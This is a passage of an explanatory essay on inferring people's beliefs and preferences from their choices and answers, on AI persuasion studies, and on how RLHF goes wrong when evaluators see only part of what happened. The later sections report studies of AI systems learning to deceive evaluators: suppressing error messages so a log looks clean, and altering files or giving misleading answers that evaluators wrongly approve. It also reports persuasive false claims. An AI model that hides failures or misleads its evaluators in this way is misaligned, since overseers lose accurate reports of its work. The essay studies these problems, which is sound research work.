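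log(π(a|s)/π(a′|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

Behaviour therefore shows only how much better one action is than another in the same state. With |S| states and |A| actions, that makes |S|(|A| − 1) numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns as

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|.

With ten states and three actions, an agent's behaviour provides 20 numbers, but there are 321 unknowns. One is the discount factor, 20 are rewards and 300 are beliefs, since the agent has a probability for each of ten next states after each of 30 combinations of state and action. The probabilities for each combination must add up to 1, so only 270 of them are free, but that still leaves 291 unknowns. Watching the agent for longer gives better estimates of the 20 numbers but doesn't provide any new ones.

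Even if the observer knows the agent's beliefs and discount factor, many reward functions can fit its behaviour. For example, a woman with a discount factor of 0.9 turns left out of her front door every morning and has breakfast at a café. She may get a reward of 2 from the breakfast and none from the walk, or 1.8 from turning left and none from the breakfast. Turning left is worth 1.8 to her in both cases, since the discounted value of the breakfast is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so she behaves the same way. When she learns that the café has moved to the other end of the street, she will turn right if her reward came from the breakfast, but keep turning left if it came from the turn itself.

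The same thing can happen with any reward function r. Attach an arbitrary number h to each state, write β for the discount factor, and define a new reward function as

r(s,a) + β × (expected h of the next state) − h(s).

The agent receives h, discounted, when it enters each state and gives h back when it leaves, so the extra amounts cancel and its choices stay the same. In the example, h is 2 for the café and 0 everywhere else. But the expected value of h depends on the old transition probabilities, so if the environment changes, the amounts no longer cancel, and two reward functions that fitted equally well predict different choices.

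This may not matter much in a stable environment. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps trained a model with 360 million parameters on 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 percent. A route planner can do well by predicting which roads people tend to like, even if it is wrong about why they like them. Economists often have to predict choices under new conditions. To predict what Danes would do if their very high tax on new cars fell, researchers had to infer preferences from behaviour under the high tax, because the tax had varied so little. An AI assistant that changes its user's circumstances has a similar problem, because it must predict what the user would want in a situation it has never seen them in.

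### Wanting to lose at chess

The discussion so far assumes that the agent chooses sensibly given its beliefs. Without that assumption, the observer can infer even less from the agent's choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call whatever turns a reward function into a policy a "planner". A person's planner includes their biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. The paper shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy.

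Consider a chess player who wins most of her games. The natural explanation is that she wants to win and chooses her moves well, but others fit every move she makes:

- She wants to lose, and is so bad at it that she always picks the move that serves her aim worst.
- She wants nothing, and follows a fixed habit in each position.
- She wants only to make the exact moves that she makes.

More games would not separate these explanations, because they predict the same move in every position. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we also can't settle the matter by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. A program for a player who is bad at losing is hardly longer than one for a player who is good at winning, since it needs only two extra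 minus signs. The fixed habit is even simpler. Any explanation has to generate the player's moves, so it can't be much shorter than a description of those moves, and the habit adds almost nothing to that description. An explanation that people would find reasonable also has to separate what she wanted from her mistakes, which makes it longer.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently strange language the reasonable explanation would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, which have no agreed definition. This means the result is not a strict proof, but it seems unlikely that an ordinary language would happen to favour our own view of human motives. Their argument also concerns behaviour alone. Lewis's interpreter, who could also look inside Karl's brain, would have more evidence.

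*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, contrasts this with scientific theories. If two theories make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, but in practice we can use either one to predict. The choice between possible preferences does matter if someone has to act on them. A coach who thinks the chess player wants to win should teach her better openings, while a coach who thinks she wants to lose should teach her worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, there is some possible reward function on which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have on any reward function.

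In practice, researchers assume a particular planner, usually one that makes the best choice apart from random slips. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is often good enough for copying a person's behaviour, but not for learning what the person wants. No realistic model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small or large errors in the inferred preferences. They cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrank as the models improved. They also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that misjudging the options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic in some cases. This mistake is easy to make about someone with false beliefs, because people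 choose among the options they think they have.

### What restores identification, and at what price

An observer who knows an agent's rewards can work out at least some of its beliefs. In the rain example, setting k to 1 makes the price equal to the credence. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues apply this approach to professional tennis. The researchers assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then use players' serve directions at each score to estimate how the players think direction affects their chances. The researchers also have to restrict the form these beliefs can take. Their assumption about rewards is sensible for tennis, but they will mistake any motive it leaves out for a belief. If a player avoids serving wide because it hurts her shoulder, they will infer that she thinks wide serves lose points.

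Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, watch someone perform tasks with known goals, estimate how the person thinks the controls work, and use that estimate to infer what the person wants in a new task. They assume that the person's understanding of the controls stays the same and that the person chooses nearly optimally given that understanding. A single task is not enough, because if the task is to reach a flag, an observer can explain any action by supposing that the person thinks it leads straight to the flag. Several tasks with different goals rule this out, because one understanding of the controls has to explain the person's behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people expect only results that some action could really produce.

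Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The beliefs they inferred explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The program could then help by working out where a player expected an action to take the craft and choosing one that would really take it there. This is good evidence that some mistakes are systematic enough to infer, although the study was small and the players had an obvious goal. The method can in principle work without known rewards, but the researchers found that this usually made the right beliefs too difficult to learn.

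Economists more often assume that people's beliefs are accurate, which they call rational expectations. The observer can then estimate the 300 transition probabilities from what actually happens. To find the rewards, the observer still needs the discount factor, which economists often assume, and some restriction on the rewards. Economists commonly fix the reward of one action in every state. In one study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, readers could always stop reading, and the researchers set the reward for stopping at zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong.

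Rational expectations may be a tolerable approximation for people buying cars, but a designer checking whether an AI system has deceived someone cannot assume that the person's beliefs are accurate, because that assumption rules out deception. It also leads to mistakes about what people want. An observer who assumes that the driver in the earlier example knows the bridge is closed will conclude that she wants to go to a closed bridge. Inferring values from evaluators' ratings carries the same risk, because ratings also depend on what the evaluators believe.

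A third approach is to observe the agent in several environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much this can achieve for an agent that always acts optimally. Some ambiguity always remains, because doubling every reward or adding 5 to all of them never changes what the agent does, and any behavior is consistent with an agent that cares about nothing. The experimenter can resolve other ambiguities by changing the environment. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that it can pass on the way. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls so that x is far away and y is close, and seeing whether the agent goes to y instead.

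An experimenter with complete control over the environment could measure every reward to any precision. She would first find the agent's best and worst states by making it choose between pairs. For every other state, she would then offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until it was indifferent. This method is close to Ramsey's, and the number of environments required grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Real experimenters have less control, but they can still gain much from trying more than one environment. Amin and Singh simulated agents on a 10 by 10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best method limited to a single maze had an average error of more than 5.

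Changing the environment can reveal what an agent wants only if the agent knows the rules of each new environment. If the café moves and a woman keeps turning left, she may like turning left, or she may not have heard that the café has moved. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if the agent may also be irrational, observing it in many more environments may not be enough to work out what it wants.

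### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Instead of assuming that they know the rewards or the beliefs, some researchers assign probabilities to combinations of the two. Suppose a guest in someone's kitchen wants either tea or coffee, and thinks that the tea is in the left cupboard and the coffee in the right, or the reverse. An observer begins by thinking all four combinations equally likely. The guest opens the left cupboard. Say she would do this with probability 0.9 if she thought the drink she wanted was there, and 0.1 otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives:

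| | Thinks the tea is on the left | Thinks the coffee is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Wants tea | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Wants coffee | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The observer still thinks it equally likely that she wants tea or coffee, and equally likely that she believes the tea is on the left or the right. But if she then says she wants tea, the probability that she thinks it is on the left rises to 0.9. *MMToM-QA* (2024) tests how well AI systems understand other minds, using questions that require this kind of inference. Each question gives either a person's goal or her belief, and the system must infer the other.

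Psychologists call this approach Bayesian theory of mind. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) applies it to sequences of actions, using a model similar to one that Baker and colleagues published in 2017. The program lists every combination of a goal and a starting state of the world and gives each a prior weight. Each time the agent acts, the program multiplies each weight by the probability of that action under that combination. The general model allows the agent's beliefs to differ from the facts, but this paper's version assumes that the agent knows the true state of the world. Inferring the agent's beliefs therefore means inferring facts that the agent can see and the observer can't. An observer using this version can learn a great deal from a well-informed agent but can't detect a false belief.

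If a method does allow for false beliefs, its conclusions depend heavily on the probability it assigns to them. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate an expert's rewards and beliefs together. They find that an expert who goes somewhere because the reward is high looks just like one who is too optimistic about what will happen there. To reduce the ambiguity, they add a prior assumption, of adjustable strength, that the expert's beliefs are accurate. In a simulation, they gave the program 100 journeys across a 5 by 5 grid to a goal in the top right corner. When the assumption was very weak, the program inferred that the expert believed in diagonal shortcuts towards the goal, which the rules did not allow, and assigned high rewards to squares far from the goal. A stronger assumption reduced both errors. But the simulated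 expert did know the rules. If it had believed in diagonal shortcuts, a strong enough assumption would have hidden its mistake.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for temptation as well as false beliefs. Its agents discount a reward d steps away by dividing it by 1 + kd, where k now measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of a day, an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, so it makes plans that it later abandons. A "naive" agent does not foresee this, while a "sophisticated" one does and avoids the temptation. The program starts with uniform priors over the agent's preferences, beliefs, impatience and tendency to choose at random, and updates them all together.

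In one of their examples, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The short route passes a doughnut shop, so he may be avoiding temptation. But the long route passes a noodle shop that is closed today, so he may have wanted noodles and settled for the café when he found the noodle shop shut. If he was confident that the noodle shop was open, he probably likes noodles a lot. If he knew it was closed, we can't tell from his route whether he likes them. When the researchers asked 40 people to explain the route, the three explanations that people favoured most were also the three that the program scored highest.

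In their last experiment, 50 participants saw someone eat at a doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once, taking the long route to the café. A program that assumed people choose what they like best, apart from random slips, would infer that he preferred doughnuts. The program that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café, and 54 percent of the participants agreed. Neither figure is very decisive. The participants' answers had a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split, and the program's figure rises if one assumes random choices are rarer.

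The diner was also fictional, so there was no true preference for the people or the program to get right. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority. Their results do fit a suggestion by Armstrong and Mindermann, who note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. They argue that behaviour alone can't settle this, so people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. Building those assumptions into a system may be the most practical way to infer people's beliefs from their choices, though the system would then make the same mistakes people make about each other. There is less reason to expect the assumptions to work for inferring an AI system's beliefs, because its behaviour comes from training and not from a human life.

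## How well can people's beliefs be measured by asking them?

An observer can ask someone what she believes instead of inferring it from her choices. But she may answer without much thought, or say what she expects the observer to like, so economists often pay people for accurate answers.

### Paying for honest answers

Some ways of paying people for their stated beliefs encourage them to exaggerate. Suppose an economist asks someone for the chance of rain tomorrow and pays her r if it rains and 1 − r if it doesn't, where r is her answer. If her credence is 0.8, she will earn 0.68 on average by saying 0.8 but 0.8 by saying 1, so she earns more by claiming to be certain.

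A proper scoring rule is a way of paying under which the truthful answer earns the most on average, whatever the person's credence. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. For someone with credence p, the average payment is

p × (1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p) × (1 − r²) = 1 − p + p² − (r − p)².

Her answer affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals p and lowers her payment otherwise. For a credence of 0.8, this gives:

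| Answer | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The incentive to be precise is weak. If the highest possible payment is $8 and she believes the probability is 0.8, answering 0.7 costs her eight cents on average. If she always says 0.5 to avoid thinking, she still earns almost nine tenths of what she would earn by answering truthfully.

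The quadratic rule also works only if she cares just about the average payment, but most people dislike risk. Suppose she values money by its square root, so that four times as much money is worth only twice as much to her. Her best answer is then about 0.74, because she gives up a little money in the likely case to get more in the unlikely one. Anyone who took that answer as her actual belief would think she was less sure than she is.

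Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, offer a way round this, which is to pay people in chances of winning a prize. In one version, the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the person wins if (1 − r)² is below that number when it rains, or if r² is below it when it stays dry. Her chances of winning are then the same figures as the payments in the table. But she can only win or not win, so her attitude to risk no longer matters and she should simply make winning as likely as possible. (Her answer will still be distorted if the prize is worth more to her on a wet day, as with the ticket on rain.)

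Another option is to measure people's attitudes to risk separately and use them to correct their answers. Offerman et al. (2009), in *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, tried this with beliefs about the future performance of stocks. If someone gives a 60 percent chance that a stock will rise and a 50 percent chance that it won't, the answers are inconsistent because they add up to more than 100 percent. The corrections reduced such inconsistencies but did not remove them, which suggests that some people had no exact probability in mind.

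### When people can see the payoffs

According to *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), early experiments favoured the binarized rule over the quadratic rule, and many economists adopted it. Testing whether such a rule makes people honest is hard because researchers don't know what people really believe. Danz and colleagues solved this problem by telling participants the right answer. A computer chose between a red urn and a blue urn, and participants learned the chance of red, such as 2 in 10, before stating how likely they thought red was. Anyone who understood the task and wanted the $8 prize should have repeated that number.

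The researchers told all participants that an accurate answer would give them the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 students differed in what else they saw.

| What participants saw | False answers, all questions | False answers when the chance of red was not 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for any answer they considered | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
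| A description of the payment method, without these chances | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Neither | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Seeing the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false answers and pulled those answers towards the middle. When the true chance was uneven, 54 percent of the false answers from participants who saw the incentives lay between the true number and one half, and only 33 percent lay towards the nearer extreme. These participants could see that lowering their stated chance of red from 0.8 to 0.7 cut their chance of winning only from 96 to 91 percent if the urn was red, and raised it from 36 to 51 percent if the urn was blue. One wrote that they at first always answered 50 percent, since that gave a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the reason, because participants who were more averse to risk in a separate test were no more likely to answer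 falsely.

In another group, participants saw their chances of winning only after each round, and false answers rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. Danz and colleagues then offered 162 people a choice between the pairs of chances without asking about their beliefs, and most did not pick the best pair. Under the quadratic rule, information about the incentives similarly raised false answers, from 25.6 to 39.2 percent.

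The same distortion appeared when people reported beliefs they had formed themselves, which is a more natural test than repeating a number. Danz and colleagues reran a well-known study in which men and women add up numbers and then estimate how they rank in their group. When participants were not shown the incentives in figures, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did. When participants saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A researcher could therefore find or miss a gender gap in confidence depending on how she explained the payment.

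*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyses the original data and confirms the bias towards the middle, but it can't show whether other people would behave the same way. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a newer online study in which Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the paid methods with simply asking people. Older studies had found that paying helped, but the newer results suggest that its theoretical advantages do not always produce better data.

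Danz and colleagues suggest asking cruder questions, such as which outcome is most likely or whether an outcome's chance is above 30 percent, with rewards that differ more sharply between answers. The answers would often be enough for a designer. For example, to find out whether a route planner has misled a driver about a bridge, the designer needs to know whether she thinks it is open, not whether her credence is 0.8 or 0.7.

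### Questions without a checkable answer

All these rules need an outcome to check the answer against. Nobody can check the answer to "did you feel that the assistant pressured you?", and users may be too embarrassed to say yes. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposes a scoring method for such questions. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

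log(share of people who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. People earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people expected, even if few people gave it.

This rewards honesty because people's own experience is evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone thinks that either 10 or 40 percent of users feel pressured, and that the two are equally likely. A user who felt pressured should now think 40 percent is four times as likely as 10, and predict that 34 percent of users will say yes. A user who did not should predict 22 percent. If everyone else is truthful, each of them can expect these scores:

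| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Felt pressured | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Did not feel pressured | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both users do best by telling the truth, even though the one who felt pressured expects to be in a minority. She thinks other people will underestimate how common her experience is, so she expects more "yes" answers than they predict.

The argument needs strong assumptions. There must be many respondents, and each must expect the others to be honest. They must also start with the same view of how opinions are distributed and update it correctly. *Collective Revelation* illustrates this assumption with a question about wine, as if each person's preference for red or white were decided by a coin toss and everyone knew how the coins were weighted. Real users may disagree about how widespread pressure is before they consult their own experience, and few would work out why honesty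 is in their interest.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The method heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful. The researchers could detect false claims only because they had invented the items, so the tests are weaker evidence about opinions and feelings, which can't be checked in a similar way. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many methods that followed Prelec's and suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

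### What people can't report

Paying people to answer honestly can't help if they don't know the answer. Nisbett and Wilson argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot tell what caused their own judgements. When asked, they give a cause that seems plausible, and they are right only if it happens to be the real one.

In a 1931 experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most then quickly thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Before swinging the cord, Maier gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that this had helped and that the swinging cord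 had not.

In a 1973 study, George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high school students' opinions on busing, the policy of transporting children to different schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed it in small groups in which one member was secretly working for the researchers and argued against everyone else. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned them that they would check their answers. On average, those who had favoured busing recalled having opposed it, and more strongly than the students who really had opposed it. None said that the discussion had changed their mind. An AI developer who asked users only afterwards whether a system had changed their views could therefore miss even a complete reversal.

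In choice-blindness experiments, people fail to notice that someone has switched their answer. In one that Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reported in 2012, people marked on a survey how far they agreed with statements about moral issues. A trick clipboard then reversed the meaning of two statements while leaving the marks in place. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally said.

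Asking can also change the answer. In a 1948 US survey, about 37 percent of people said the country should admit Communist reporters when this question came first. The figure was 73 percent among people who were first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, presumably because many of them wanted to apply the same rule to both sides. It's hard to say which figure was the true level of support. Some people may not have had a settled opinion until the interviewer asked.

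Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the statistical tests behind their position were inappropriate. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats their dispute with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, two psychologists who defended some kinds of verbal report, as typical of a polarised debate about introspection. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence concerns why people think something, not what they think. A driver who can't explain why she trusts her route planner can still say whether she thinks the bridge is open, but whether the planner manipulated her depends on why she thinks so.

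### What persuasion studies measure

Researchers who study whether AI systems can change people's minds mostly measure beliefs by asking people about them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. Comparing the other groups with the control group removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as any caused by answering the same question twice.

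In the first two experiments, the AI models raised agreement by about 14 points more than the control conversation did. Champion debaters raised it by about 8 points more, even though they had chosen the topics and been paid for around eight hours of preparation. In the fourth experiment, the human persuaders were professional fundraisers, and people received a £1 bonus, any part of which they could give to the charity Save the Children. The researchers also contacted people again months later.

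| Effect compared with the control conversation | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement just after the conversation | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Agreement 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points (not detectable) |
| Share of the £1 bonus donated | 21.3 points | 6.6 points |
| Share of a new £1 bonus donated about 4.5 months later | Not detectable | Not detectable |

(The first two rows cover only conversations with a follow-up, so the first differs slightly from the figures above.)

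A change in stated agreement with a policy is some evidence of a change in belief, but agreement reflects both beliefs about what the policy would do and views about what matters. People may also change their answers out of politeness or because they have guessed what the study is about. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such compliance would be unlikely to last for months. That seems right for the part of the effect that lasted, but only about a seventh of the original effect did. The rest could have been compliance, or a real change of mind that faded as people forgot the arguments or heard others.

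Donations show that the AI models could affect more than what people say, since giving away the bonus costs money. However, choices generally depend on what people want as well as what they believe, and a donation depends partly on generosity. The AI model was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, so it may have convinced people that their money would do more good. But people also rated it above the fundraisers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that they were asked about, including stirring emotions and appealing to regret, and these ratings can't show which of the seven moved people to give. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so it isn't safe to infer one from the other.

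All these figures are averages over many people, so they can't show whether a particular person would have changed her mind without the conversation. A rule against manipulating individual users would need that information. Questioning every user before and after every conversation would be impractical and might itself affect them, which is one reason researchers sometimes use a language model in place of the listener.

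The size of a change in belief also doesn't show whether it came from manipulation or from good argument. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other studies which found that AI models could talk people out of conspiracy theories and also into them. A scale that records how strongly someone believes a theory would register both as successful persuasion.

Separating the two requires looking at how the persuasion worked. The AI models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one group of models to human speed and message length, this fell to about 12, and the models did no better than the debaters. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers can't tell whether people weighed each claim or just took a long list as a sign of a strong case. Giving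 people relevant facts is a respectable way to change their minds, but if people were responding to the length of the list, even true claims may have persuaded them for a bad reason.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. So a developer can't rely on even honest users to report that a system has misled them, and will have to check the system's claims against the facts.

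## What goes wrong when human feedback rests on a mistaken belief?

Developers train many AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. If those people can't tell when a system has misled them, they may reward it for doing so.

The usual way to train an AI system on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An evaluator, who may be a paid rater or an ordinary user, looks at two examples of the system's behaviour and says which is better. The developer fits a reward function to many of these comparisons and then trains the system's policy to score highly on it. This is useful because most people can recognise a good summary more easily than they can write a rule for one. But evaluators can only judge what they believe the system did, and that belief may be mistaken.

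In 2017, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described an early case in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that the evaluators sometimes gave good marks because they thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. They wanted the right outcome and were mistaken only about the hand's position, but training used their marks to reward what the hand had actually done.

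### Hiding an error message

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out when this kind of mistake leads training astray. They call the total reward for everything that happened in a run its return, G. In the standard model of RLHF, an evaluator who has seen two complete runs, A and B, chooses between them with probabilities that satisfy

log(probability of choosing A / probability of choosing B) = β × (G(A) − G(B)),

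where β measures how reliably she picks the better one. If β is 1 and A is worth one point more to her, she picks A 73 percent of the time. With enough comparisons, a developer could work out every difference in return. That is enough to find the best policy, because adding the same amount to every return changes nothing.

The trouble starts with partial observability, when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. She then has to guess at the rest, so Lang and colleagues give her a credence in each run that could have produced what she saw. She judges an observation o by its apparent return, which is the average

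apparent return of o = sum over runs of (her credence in the run, given o) × G(run).

A developer who treats a human evaluator's choices as if the evaluator had seen everything will train the policy with the highest apparent return, which may not have the highest actual return.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (a software package that needs the driver) normally, or try to install it with a setting that suppresses error messages. The evaluator sees only a log. The driver is worth 1 to her, and a working copy of CUDA adds 10. A failed installation subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides the failure.

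If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or hidden a failure, for a return of −5. Suppose she thinks these are equally likely, so the log has an apparent return of −2. A failure shown in the log has an apparent return of −4. When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the three policies compare as follows.

| What the assistant does after installing the driver | Average return | Average apparent return |
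|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA normally | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The assistant learns to hide errors because this looks best to the evaluator, even though installing CUDA normally is better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the best policy, it looks better to the evaluator and she overestimates its return by more on average. In the example, she overestimates the return by 1.5. She knows that the assistant might hide errors, and her credence that a silent log conceals a failure is one half, but hiding errors stops benefiting the assistant only if that credence is above five sixths.

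This definition builds on Park and colleagues' definition of deception and, like theirs, leaves out what the assistant believes or intends. But calculating the apparent return requires knowing what the evaluator believes.

Making evaluators more suspicious can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the evaluator has a credence of 0.9 that a silent log conceals a failure. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1. But stopping produces a silent log, which has an apparent return of −4.4. Trying to install CUDA without hiding errors has an average return of −2.5, and the evaluator judges this correctly because the log shows what happened. Trying while hiding errors has an apparent return of about −2.9. So training favours an attempt that will probably fail, because its log proves that the assistant isn't hiding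 anything.

Lang and colleagues use the term "overjustification" for when a policy makes the evaluator underestimate its return by less, but lowers the actual return. They compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire hour-long weekly meeting going through last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have been enough and the rest could have been used for planning. The supervisor is better informed, but the project suffers.

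They prove that these are the only two ways for training to go wrong in their model, if each run always produces the same observation. More precisely, if the policy that looks best isn't the best, and the best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In simulations of the CUDA example, the trained assistant switched from hiding errors to installing normally at exactly the point they had calculated.

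An ideal reasoner who knew exactly which policy had produced the log would make no error on average. If she knew that the assistant always hid errors, she would read a silent log as a failure. Lang and colleagues treat this as unrealistic, and another reason to doubt that evaluators could do it is that training changes the policy. An untrained assistant may rarely suppress error messages, so an evaluator can reasonably take silence to mean that nothing failed. If she keeps doing so, training will reward the assistant for hiding errors from her.

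### Trained models and real evaluators

The CUDA example is deliberately simple, and its evaluator is a formula. Other researchers have trained systems on feedback from programs that stand in for an evaluator. In one case that Lang and Forré describe, by Cloud and colleagues (2024), the overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad. The agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, by Denison and colleagues (2024), a language model altered a file without the simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that the evaluator believed a checklist was complete.

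In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions and write programs, and had people with limited time or expertise judge the results. These people came to think the models were performing better than they were.

One explanation is that the reward used in training was imperfect, and the models learned to exploit people's weaknesses. Wen and colleagues tested this by training models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but people's approval of them rose only slightly or even fell. The training had not improved the explanations that came with the answers, so people often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure.

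This is good evidence that the choice of reward matters, since the perfect reward had fewer of these side effects. It also shows that approval can fail to reflect real improvements. A company that used approval to decide whether to release a more accurate model might reject it because its explanations were poor. But the perfect reward isn't a general solution, because someone has to know the right answer already, and developers use human feedback largely for tasks where nobody has a list of right answers.

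These were language models from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable. On the same questions, a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes to cover up. But developers also give newer models harder work, which takes evaluators longer to check. Evaluators would probably miss many false claims, as people did in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Those researchers did not train models on the participants' reactions. If someone did, those reactions would do little to discourage false claims.

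### Knowing what the evaluator believes

If a developer knew that evaluators believed the robot hand was grasping the ball, she could treat their high ratings as approval of grasping the ball rather than of what the hand was actually doing. Lang and colleagues tested this approach in simulations, using two settings of the CUDA example and two of a similar one in which an assistant decides whether to install NumPy, a package for the Python programming language. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four settings. A version that accounted for the evaluator's exact credences found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

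In the remaining case, the one in the table, the assistant still learned to hide errors because a successful installation of CUDA produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The evaluator's feedback therefore reveals only the average value she places on the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks they are equally likely. Both are in fact worth 10 to her, but her feedback would be the same if an ordinary success were worth 0 and a success with errors suppressed were worth 20. With those values, the average return is 8 for hiding errors and −1.5 for installing normally.

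More feedback would not help, because every comparison would come out the same on either set of values. In general, the evaluator's feedback can't distinguish a return function G from G + D if

sum over runs of (her credence in the run, given o) × D(run) = 0 for every observation o.

Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of all such differences D that some reward function could produce. If the set contains only zero, the evaluator's feedback determines the return function up to a constant. This is true in the NumPy example, where other logs determine what each outcome is worth, but not in the CUDA example. So even knowing exactly what an evaluator believes may not be enough to infer what she wants from her feedback. Similarly, an observer who knew an agent's beliefs but saw only its choices could not determine its rewards.

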